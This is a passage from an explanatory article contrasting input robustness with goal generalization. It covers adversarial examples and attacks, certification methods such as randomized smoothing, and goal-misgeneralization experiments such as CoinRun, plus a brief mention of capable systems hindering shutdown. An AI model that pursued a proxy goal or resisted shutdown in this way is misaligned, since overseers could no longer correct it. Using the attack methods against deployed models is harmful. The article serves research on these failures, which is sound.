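# Robustness to input perturbations and generalization of goals: why the first is not evidence of the second

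## What are input robustness and goal generalization?

A machine learning system has input robustness when its output stays the same, or stays correct, under every change to its input within a stated bound. Goal generalization is how the goal that a system's behaviour serves carries over to situations outside its training. It succeeds when that goal is still the one the developers intended. Researchers use the word "robustness" for both, and also for the ability to keep performing well when cameras, weather or users change.

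The best-known failure of input robustness involves a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a neural network that classifies images, labelled the photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then moved every colour value in the image up or down by 0.007, choosing each direction to increase the network's error. That corresponds to the smallest change an 8-bit image can record, which is too small for people to see. GoogLeNet labelled the altered image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

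The standard illustration of goal generalization is a thought experiment from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). An agent (a system that acts step by step in some environment) receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze and 0 otherwise, and all the doors in its training mazes happen to be red. It then enters a maze with a blue door and a red object that is not a door. The agent may walk to the blue door, or it may walk just as skillfully to the red object, because "reach a door" and "reach something red" earned the same reward in every maze it had seen.

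In the panda case, the network answers wrongly even though nothing that matters to a person has changed. The change in the maze is easy to see, and an agent that walks to the red object makes no navigation error.

### How training shapes behaviour

Developers train such systems instead of writing their rules by hand. They choose an objective function, which scores the system's outputs, and a learning algorithm, which searches for a version of the system that scores well. A neural network has many adjustable values, called parameters. The algorithm runs the network on some examples, computes the score, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeats this many times. An image classifier's score depends on labels that people have attached to photographs, and the maze agent's score is its reward.

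For language models, the score often comes from human judgement. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model towards outputs that people judge desirable and away from undesirable ones. Developers commonly train another network, a reward model, to predict these judgements and stand in for the people. The overseer is the person or model whose judgements supply the training signal, so a reward model is a learned overseer.

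Training uses a limited set of examples. The training distribution is the range of situations these examples come from, together with how often each situation occurs. The maze agent's training distribution contains no blue doors, so its score doesn't measure what it does in front of one. Suppose training could produce either of two networks, one that heads for doors and one that heads for red things. Both score 1 in every training maze, so which one results depends on other influences, such as the network's design, its random starting values, or which pattern is easier to learn. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) links failures of this sort to underspecification, where a deep network can learn many patterns that explain the training distribution equally well, and developers may have to provide additional information to settle which one it learns.

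In the maze, reaching a door is the intended goal, which is what the developers want the system to do both in training and beyond it. Reaching something red is a proxy goal, a different goal that earns the same reward in training. The maze with the blue door and the red object is a distinguishing situation, where the intended goal and the proxy goal require different actions. The developers wrote the reward correctly, since it is given for reaching doors, as they wanted. The ambiguity comes entirely from the choice of mazes.

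A distribution shift is any difference between the situations in training and those in use. Some shift is often unavoidable. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) lists people and other agents who interfere, materials that a robot's limbs cannot handle, and mechanical wear, all of which may be absent from a controlled training setting. Whether a shift endangers the goal depends on how many distinguishing situations it brings. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses α for the share of distinguishing situations in training and β for their larger share in deployment. The worrying combination is α close to zero and β close to one. If one training maze in ten thousand had a blue door and a red decoy, an agent that always chose red would lose at most a ten-thousandth of its possible reward, so there would be very little pressure on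 the learning algorithm to correct it. The same agent could fail almost every time in deployment if nearly every maze there had a blue door and a red decoy.

### Small changes to one input

Input robustness became a research topic because changes too small to see turned out to fool networks that otherwise recognize images well. Such changes don't alter what a picture shows, so a good network was expected to ignore them. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) tested this by using an optimization procedure to search for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. The search succeeded for every image tried, on every network studied. In one set of altered photographs, the network AlexNet labelled every picture an ostrich. Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained separately on different data, so the weakness was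 not specific to one training run.

They called these inputs adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model err. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Changes calculated to cause errors, with a standard deviation of around 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero. A model can therefore handle typical disturbances well and still fail on a much smaller one that someone has searched for.

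Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to the fact that much of what a network computes is a weighted sum of its inputs. If every one of *n* inputs moves by a small step ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size *m*, the sum moves by ε × *m* × *n*. Each input changes too little to notice, but an image may have 150,000 colour values. For example, with a step of 0.007 and an average weight size of 0.01, the sum moves by 10.5, which may be enough to change the answer. Random noise does not have this effect because its positive and negative contributions to the sum mostly cancel.

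The same paper tried adversarial training as a remedy, which means training a model on inputs chosen because it currently fails on them. On handwritten digits, this cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the model's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. The method needs a correct label for each altered image, and it can reuse the original's label because the alteration is too small to change what the picture shows. For inputs further from the training examples, there is no label to copy, so someone has to decide what the right behaviour would be.

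Input robustness means that no small change to a given input changes the model's output. A change counts as small if it lies within a set bound, such as a maximum change per pixel or, for text, a maximum number of edited words. Testing many changes cannot establish that the output holds for every change within the bound, so some researchers seek a robustness certificate, a proof that no perturbation within the bound changes the model's output on that input. Nothing follows about inputs outside the bound.

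Carlini and colleagues give two reasons to study adversarial examples. One is that some attackers are real, such as people who want to get material past a content filter. The other is that searching for the worst case can teach engineers about a system even if nobody is likely to attack it, such as a self-driving car in the hardest possible conditions. Researchers have worked on attacks, defences and explanations for more than a decade, and theorists still study adversarial examples, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

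### New conditions, same task

Most of the input changes that a deployed system meets are noticeable and not caused by an attacker. Fog, for example, alters a photograph by far more than 0.007 per colour value. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) groups such changes under non-adversarial robustness and gives as examples sensor noise, image compression, lighting, weather and gradual drift over time. A definition of robustness as tolerance of tiny perturbations does not cover them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes this point about the adversarial framework and calls for models of robustness that include natural, possibly unbounded variation such as bad lighting or camera defects.

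A system performs well under ordinary distribution shift if it still does its task well on average in the new conditions, even if it fails in a few cases. Engineers can check this by collecting photographs from a new camera, or requests from new users, and measuring accuracy again. This works because the task has not changed. Everyone agrees that a panda photographed in fog should still be labeled a panda, so worse performance shows up as lower accuracy.

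### New situations and the intended goal

Goal generalization succeeds when a system's behaviour still serves the intended goal in situations nobody sampled. "Goal" here need not imply that the system wants anything. Hubinger and colleagues use the term behavioural objective for the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimize, and an observer can ascribe one without knowing how the system works internally. They concede that in this loose sense even a bottle cap has an objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. The description becomes informative when a system reaches the same kind of outcome by different routes in different circumstances, such as when an agent finds the red object in one unfamiliar maze after another.

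An agent can fail in an unfamiliar maze by blundering into walls and reaching nothing, or by going straight to the wrong object. *2-D Robustness*, a short note that grew out of the work on learned optimization, describes the first as a failure of capabilities to generalize and the second as a failure of the objective to generalize while the capabilities do. It proposes treating robustness as two quantities instead of one. More robustness is then not always better, because for some systems confusion in a new situation would be preferable to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. Such competent pursuit, in a system that behaved well within its training distribution, is now called goal misgeneralization. It has occurred, for instance, in the video game CoinRun, where agents that had learned to reach a coin ignored it once researchers moved it.

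It is debatable how sharp this division is. The note acknowledges that its two quantities have no obvious measure. In the discussion beneath it, one commenter held that the panda image shows only a failure of capability, since a classifier is not pursuing an objective of its own. Another asked why it should not count as a failure of the objective, if the objective is to classify pandas accurately. Goodfellow and colleagues had already taken adversarial examples as a sign that classifiers do not learn the concepts behind the labels. They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work on naturally occurring data but fail elsewhere. On that reading, the panda network, like the agent that heads for red, learned something that merely coincided with what its developers wanted. The two failures are therefore similar in origin, but this does not settle whether removing one would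 remove the other.

Goal generalization is also harder to test, because it concerns situations that nobody has sampled. Once researchers have watched the agent in a maze with a blue door, they have sampled that situation. A bad result refutes the claim that the goal carries over, but a good result supports it only to the extent that the tested mazes resemble the untested ones.

### One word for three properties

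Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, recommend asking of any robustness claim what is robust and what it is robust to. The answers differ for each of the properties above.

| Property | What changes | What has to hold | Reach of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input robustness | Details of one input | The output | Every change within a stated bound |
| Performance under ordinary distribution shift | Cameras, weather, users | Accuracy, or another measure of the task | The new conditions, on average |
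| Goal generalization | The situation, in ways nobody sampled | The goal that the behaviour serves | Situations outside the training distribution, which nobody can list in full |

People rarely make these distinctions when they use the word "robustness". In computer vision alone, Tamponi and colleagues found it used to mean accuracy on held-out test images, generalization across domains, tolerance of corrupted images and resistance to attack. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but sets no metrics or thresholds for robustness. Writers on AI safety also apply the word to goals. Hubinger and colleagues described an objective that matches the intended one only on past training data as "a potentially dangerous robustness problem". *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) presents its subject as a subset of robustness failures, and an earlier version of *Goal Misgeneralization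 in Deep Reinforcement Learning* used the phrase "objective robustness failure".

Each of these usages is legitimate, since each concerns something that ought to survive a change. But the shared vocabulary makes it easy to mistake evidence of input robustness for evidence of goal generalization. OpenAI once recommended adversarial examples to researchers as "a concrete problem in AI safety" that they could address in the short term. The recommendation was about security, and OpenAI added that other aspects of machine learning security would need work too, but a reader who takes "AI safety" to mean keeping systems to their intended goals could easily conclude that it also concerned goals. Similar confusion occurs within technical fields. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that researchers often describe their methods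 with broad labels for shift but test them against particular disturbances, and that a good result under one disturbance does not by itself establish robustness to untested ones.

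## What does a guarantee of robustness to input changes promise?

A guarantee of input robustness covers a particular set of changes, and someone has to choose that set. The choice is explicit in the formula behind most adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe training as a contest. An attacker picks the worst allowed change to each input, and the developer picks the model that does best against such an attacker:

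> min over θ of { average over (x, y) from D of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] }

- θ stands for the model's parameters.
- x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its reference label. The label comes from outside the model, usually from a person.
- D is the training distribution.
- S is the perturbation set, for example every change that moves no colour value by more than some ε. A single change from this set is δ.
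- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output on the altered input departs from y.

The formula applies the original input's label to the altered input and includes no check that the label is correct. If someone has labelled a wolf "dog", adversarial training makes the answer "dog" harder to change. Some definitions don't use a label. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) calls an altered input adversarial if it is close to the original and the model's outputs for the two differ. The reference is then the model's answer to the original input, whether or not that answer is right.

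The formula takes the worst case only over the changes in S. The part outside the square brackets is an ordinary average over the training distribution, so a situation that never occurs in training adds nothing to that average. Anderson and colleagues also describe a broader method, distributionally robust optimization, in which the attacker may alter the distribution itself within a set distance of the training data. Developers still have to choose that distance and supply the labels.

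### Tests and proofs

Finding the true maximum inside the brackets is usually infeasible because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks within S, so developers approximate it with an attack. A standard attack, projected gradient descent, shifts the input slightly in the direction that raises the loss, moves it back into S if it has left, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the peaks it reached were of very similar height. They conjectured that other attacks that use the gradient of the loss would do little better. Their best network for handwritten digits was more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried, and their network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, was 46% accurate.

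These results show empirical robustness, meaning that no attack tried so far has lowered accuracy further. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their search could not rule out an isolated point with higher loss. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had only empirical support.

Certified robustness rests on a proof. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, treat a certificate as a yes-or-no decision about one input. A yes means the proof succeeded. A no means the model may be vulnerable, or the method may have been too weak to prove that it isn't.

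Exact methods avoid this ambiguity by determining whether a harmful change exists, but they require a lot of computation. According to Cohen and colleagues, as of 2019 none had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (the outputs of individual units), too small for realistic image recognition.

### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Cohen and colleagues' own method works with a network of any size, because it needs only the network's answers. It turns an existing classifier into a new one, called the smoothed classifier, and certifies the new one:

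1. Add Gaussian noise to the image. Every colour value moves by its own random amount, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Have the original network classify the noisy copy, and repeat this many times with fresh noise. The label with the most votes is the smoothed classifier's answer.
3. Use the vote counts to calculate pA, a lower bound on the probability of the winning label, and pB, an upper bound on the probability of any other label.
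4. Calculate the certified radius, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every altered image whose distance from the original is less than R. This distance is Euclidean, which means it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each colour value.

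The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. Altering the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues showed that, among all networks that give the winning label with probability pA, that label loses the most votes when the boundary between the two labels is flat and at right angles to the shift. For such a network, the winning label's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − |δ|/σ), where |δ| is the length of the shift and Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a probability. The label keeps its majority as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which equals R when pB is 1 − pA. Any other network with the same vote shares does at least as well. No larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone, since for any longer shift some network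 with the same shares would change its answer.

Suppose σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. A shift of length 0.3 would leave the winning label with at least 75% of the vote, and a shift of 0.64 could bring it down to 50%.

An attacker can change a few colour values a lot or many values slightly and stay within this radius. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 colour values. If they run from 0 to 1, an attacker who changes only one can move it by 0.64, or 163 of the 255 grey levels. An attacker who changes every value equally can move each by only 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.0017, which is about 0.4 of one grey level. The change that caused the panda to be classified as a gibbon moved every value by 0.007. On an image of this size, that gives a distance of 2.7, more than four times the certified radius.

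The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against, with a standard deviation of about 128 grey levels in this example. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the original network may still change its answer when someone alters the image slightly.

Because the vote probabilities come from sampling, the certificate holds only with high probability. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, says the usual practice is to run the network 100,000 times per input and allow a 0.001 probability of wrongly claiming robustness. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the standard calculation gives a pA of at most about 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 1.9 when σ is 0.5.

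### Why the bound per pixel is so small

The figure of 0.4 of a grey level reflects a general limit. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows how this limit depends on *d*, the number of values in the input, and *p*, a number that sets how distance is measured. Euclidean distance has *p* = 2, and a higher *p* gives more weight to the largest single change. For *p* above 2, the largest radius that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). For a bound on the change to each colour value, *p* is infinite and the rate becomes 1/√d. An image with four times as many values then has half the certified change per value, if the noise and the votes stay the same.

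Other kinds of noise do little better. Kumar and colleagues proved a ceiling for all noise that is symmetric and affects each value independently and in the same way. In the worked example, that ceiling is about 0.7 of a grey level per value, compared with the 0.4 that Gaussian noise achieves. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar limit for every smoothing scheme that relies only on how often each label occurs under noise, even if the type of noise varies from image to image. This result does not rule out better guarantees from methods that use more information about the network.

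More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes images harder to recognize. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly with σ at 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images remain recognizable under more noise, so developers can raise σ along with the resolution. This partly offsets the trade-off, but it doesn't help when the image size is fixed.

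### What current certificates achieve for images and text

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Zargarbashi and colleagues report 51.6% at a radius of 0.5 for a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, with a step that removes noise before classification. Methods that analyse a network's internal structure can require much less computation, since some run the network only once. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' comparison, the best of these methods reached 41.2% at a radius of 0.14, while smoothing an older network reached 56.1% at the same radius.

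Their own proposal reduces the computation that smoothing requires by weakening the guarantee. It promises that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs would be approved even though an attacker had changed the model's answer, whereas a standard certificate concerns each input separately. The certification step then takes one run of the network instead of 1,950. Because the limit holds only on average, it may fail for particular classes of input. A distribution shift can also invalidate it, because the unaltered inputs must resemble a sample collected beforehand.

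Text needs a different measure of distance because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small numerical amounts. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, count edits to tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. Their method deletes tokens at random, classifies what remains and takes a vote over many such deletions. Two texts that differ by a few edits share many of the same shortened versions, so their votes must be similar. The certificate covers insertions, deletions and substitutions, even though the method only deletes. Longer texts tolerate more deletion, and the method adjusts its deletion rate to the length of the text.

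Huang and colleagues report that their certificates cover a median number of texts up to 30 orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods did. That gain can correspond to only about five more edits, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text of 100 tokens has more than 10³¹ variants that differ from it in exactly five places.

Running a large language model thousands of times on long inputs takes a lot of computation. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by first having a language model discard the less important words. It then replaces some of the remaining words with near-synonyms, drops versions whose meaning has drifted, and takes a vote over the model's answers to the rest. The substitutions it guards against can look harmless. In the paper's example, changing "thoughtful" to "polite" in a comment about an airline led a model to misjudge the comment's sentiment.

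The certificate depends on the chance that the method keeps a changed word. Suppose it keeps four words out of twenty at random and replaces the others. If an attacker has changed one word, the method has a 20% chance of keeping it. If the attacker has changed three, the chance of keeping at least one is 51%. The winning answer's lead has to exceed twice this chance multiplied by γ, a number between 0 and 1 for how reliably the replacements restore the meaning. With γ at 1, a lead of more than 40 percentage points certifies one changed word, but three changed words would require a lead of 102 points, which is impossible. A lower γ makes larger certificates possible, so the guarantee depends on using an accurate value for γ. The guarantee also counts changes to the shortened text, and one edit to the full text might alter which words remain after shortening.

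The theorems in both papers apply only to a model that chooses from a fixed list of labels, not to one that writes free-form answers. A hostile prompt written from scratch is also outside their scope, because it differs from an ordinary request by far more than a few edits.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also report the share of inputs that receive a certificate, whether or not the label is correct. Their figures for text come from applying an earlier deletion-based certificate to RoBERTa, a comparatively small language model, as it sorts news articles into four topics.

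| Classifier | Bound | Certified | Certified and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Distance 0.25 | 79.0% | 55.2% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Distance 0.5 | 68.4% | 51.6% |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 1 token edit | 89.3% | 84.7% |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 3 token edits | 61.8% | 60.3% |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 5 token edits | 14.6% | 14.5% |

About a quarter of the vision transformer's answers that are certified at a distance of 0.5 are wrong. The proof is just as valid for these images, because it shows only that the answer stays the same within that distance.

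### One action or a whole episode

Certifying an agent is harder, because each action affects what the agent encounters next. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two guarantees. A certificate on one action gives a distance within which an attacker can alter the agent's observation in a particular state without changing the agent's action. A certificate on total reward guarantees a minimum reward over an episode, even if an attacker alters every observation by up to a set amount.

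For single actions, Wu and colleagues adapted Cohen and colleagues' formula. Their agents use a network that estimates how much reward will follow each available action. The method averages these estimates over noisy versions of the observation and rescales them to lie between 0 and 1. The scores of the best and second-best actions then replace pA and pB. If the two scores are 0.6 and 0.5 and σ is 0.5, the radius is only about 0.06. The radius is therefore small when the top two actions have similar scores, even if either action would have worked equally well. In the video game Pong, the certified radius varied between states in a pattern that repeated during play.

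Certificates for individual actions are hard to combine into a certificate for total reward. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) explains why. If every action in an episode has a certificate, the attacker cannot change what the agent does. At any step without a certificate, one has to follow every action the agent might take, and each leads to different later states. With two possible actions at each of 20 such steps, there are more than a million sequences of actions to check. When actions are continuous, such as the force applied by a motor, it may be possible to prove that an attack changes an action only slightly, but the effect on reward is still hard to bound because a small difference in force can have complicated consequences.

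Wu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by treating the whole episode as a single function of its observations and smoothing that function. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends this work to a measure of reward that also penalizes unpredictable results. Li and colleagues computed certified minimums for agents that land a simulated spacecraft or balance a pole on a cart. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher minimums, but too much caution lowered them.

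This work limits the attacker's total change over the entire episode, whereas Wu and colleagues allow a change of a given size at every step. In both cases the attacker alters only what the agent observes, not the spacecraft's true position. To keep the mathematics manageable, Li and colleagues assume that the attacker alters only the first observation, reasoning that the effects of that change carry through the rest of the episode. The minimum is measured in the reward that the developers specified for that environment, so an agent with a wrong goal can have a high minimum if its behaviour earns full reward there.

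### What a certificate holds fixed

Every certificate described here takes three things as given:

- The input at its centre. For a classifier this is one image or text, and the next input needs a certificate of its own. In use, an attacker may already have altered the input that the system receives, so the bound has to reach back from there to the original. For an agent's total reward, the starting state takes the place of the input, and the rules of the environment and its reward function are fixed as well.
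- The bound, which specifies both the kind of change and its size. A certificate for a Euclidean distance of 0.64 does not cover a photograph taken in fog, and one for three token edits does not cover a paraphrase of the whole sentence.
- The output or label taken as correct. The proof starts from the answer that the model gives at the centre, or from a label that someone has supplied, and shows that this answer survives every change within the bound. Whether it was the right answer has to be established separately. For an agent's total reward, the reward function has this role.

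## How can a system stay competent in a new situation and pursue the wrong goal?

As the maze with red doors illustrated, a correct reward alone cannot distinguish the intended goal from a proxy that earns the same score in every training situation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists two conditions for an agent to competently pursue the wrong goal. First, training must be varied enough for the agent's skills to carry over to new situations. An agent trained on too little variety tends to memorize a sequence of moves and fail when its surroundings change. Second, a proxy goal must correlate with the intended goal in training and diverge from it later. Neither condition is unusual, because developers vary the training situations to produce skills that carry over, and complex environments contain many proxies.

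Whether the agent learns the proxy under these conditions depends on which goal is easier to learn, and proxies often have an advantage. A proxy may depend on simpler features of the environment, or it may be achieved more often and so give the learner more frequent feedback. The paper compares this to human evolution. Natural selection works through the number of descendants people leave, but people mostly care about things such as food and love, which served as proxies for leaving descendants.

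### What counts as goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in a simulated three-dimensional world. The correct order changes from one episode to the next, and the agent earns a reward for a correct visit and a penalty for a wrong one. During training, the agent shared the world with a bot that always took the correct order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then ran two tests. In one, they replaced the bot with another that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe its own past rewards. In the other test, they turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map.

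Only the first test produced goal misgeneralization. The paper's definition rests on two terms. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief further training, would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is *consistent* with a goal if it already does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralization then occurs in a new setting when:

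- the model is capable of the intended goal,
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The first condition excludes systems that could not have done the right thing. Suppose the camera on the agent trained on red doors could not detect blue doors. The agent might still walk to the red object, but no quick tuning would get it to the blue door, so this would be a failure of capability. The paper's account of capability is provisional and doesn't specify how quick the tuning has to be.

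*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* had earlier used a definition without the capability condition. It asks whether the agent earns low reward in the new setting while still acting in a goal-directed way. To make "goal-directed" precise, it compares two explanations of the path τ that the agent took:

> p_agt(τ) = sum over goals R of [ p(τ | R) × prior(R) ]
>
> p_dev(τ) = sum over devices d of [ p(τ | d) × prior(d) ]

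One test of whether behaviour is goal-directed compares two probabilities for the path the system took. The first, p_agt, is the probability of that path if it came from an agent pursuing one of the possible goals. The second is its probability if it came from a device, a fixed rule for reacting to inputs that has no goal. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if p_agt is larger on average.

The researchers tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with paths they had constructed themselves. For paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location, the method gave a probability of more than 99.9% that an agent had produced them. That probability fell to about 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. The method therefore distinguished the two failures on the grid, but the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

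### Why more capability can make things worse

*2-D Robustness* uses two axes, which it calls capability and alignment. The sphere agent with the inverted view scores low on capability, while the agent that follows the wrong bot scores high on capability and low on alignment.

More capability helps only if the intended goal also carries over to the new situation. A sphere agent that stands still or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, whereas one that skillfully follows the wrong bot ends far below zero. If engineers made the agent immune to the inverted view without changing its goal, it would no longer get stuck when it met the wrong bot with its view inverted, and its score would fall much further. The concern in the note is a system capable enough to hinder people who try to shut it down, which is dangerous only if its skills extend to situations in which people try.

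One commenter on the note suggested measuring capability separately by inferring a reward function from the system's behaviour in the new situation, then training a fresh system until it performs equally well on that function. The number of training steps needed would indicate how competent the original behaviour was. Another commenter argued that the distinction matters for deciding what to work on, because failures of capability may disappear as systems grow while failures of alignment may get worse. Both comments assume that observers can distinguish a system's goal from its competence, which others in the discussion doubted.

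### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also reports the original experiment, which used the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels.

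The researchers then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still dealt competently with enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. In training, going right and getting the coin had earned exactly the same reward.

The agent might have learned a goal other than "go right" that also explains this behaviour, such as reaching the wall at the end. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 trials and went straight through it every time, which supports "go right".

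The same test showed that two components of the system had learned different goals. An actor chooses actions, and a critic estimates how much reward will follow; the critic's estimates guide the actor's training. In the levels with a permeable wall, the critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall, just before it passed through. In a separate comparison of 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the estimates. The critic had therefore learned something like "reach the wall", and the actor had learned a proxy for that goal, which was itself a proxy for the intended one. An actor could in principle learn a proxy even if its critic had learned the intended goal.

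They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in varying shares of the levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels, which would be about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly improved goal generalization, and larger shares improved it further. With 2% random placement, an agent that always ran to the end would have lost at most about 2% of its possible reward, but that was enough to change what the agents learned. The original 100,000 levels varied widely in obstacles and layout, but the coin was always at the end, so training did not distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end of the level.

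An agent sometimes collects the coin by accident on its way to the end. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how often an agent would touch the coin if the coin were invisible. Even agents that had never seen a displaced coin in training touched it slightly more often than that, so the coin had some influence on them.

### Proxies that fit training only roughly

An agent can learn a proxy that matches the intended goal less closely during training than the one in CoinRun, where the match was perfect. In a related experiment, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Other agents, trained with the cheese anywhere inside a region around the corner, kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Varying the goal's location had less effect here than in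 CoinRun, probably because heading for the corner still brought the mouse close to the cheese.

Another agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which required a key. Its training mazes contained twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent detoured to collect every key before it opened the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

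*Goal Misgeneralization* describes a case in which training contained clear evidence of the intended goal. An agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed a monster on contact. The agent trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present and shields were valuable. In test episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though it had been rewarded many times for apples and never for shields. The mistaken preference persisted because it reduced the agent's reward so little in short episodes. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, did not make this mistake.

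A language model can show the same pattern without any change to its parameters. Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, received a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating an expression. Each example contained two unknown values, which the model had to ask for. When the expression was 6 + 2, which has no unknown values, the model still asked, "What's 6?" The prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known, but always asking at least one question was also consistent with every example.

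In all these cases, the researchers or the game's designers rewarded or demonstrated only the intended behaviour. The researchers deliberately made most of the training situations narrow enough for a proxy to be available, but they did not train the system to pursue it. The sphere agent is even closer to ordinary practice, because other researchers had already built it to study learning by imitation.

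### What 108 maze agents came to prefer

These experiments show that an agent can learn a proxy, but they give little indication of which proxy it will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies this question systematically. Its agents moved through small mazes in search of an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step.

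Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal. They then trained eight copies of each agent further, one on each of the eight red or black goals. This gave 108 agents in total, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

None of these agents had seen two objects in one maze. Brown and Young tested them on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which included a colour and shapes that were new to the agents. They ran 100 episodes for each pair and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

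The agents could have behaved erratically, since nothing in their training had rewarded one choice over another. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent. The chance that the agent chooses object A over object B is then:

> 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

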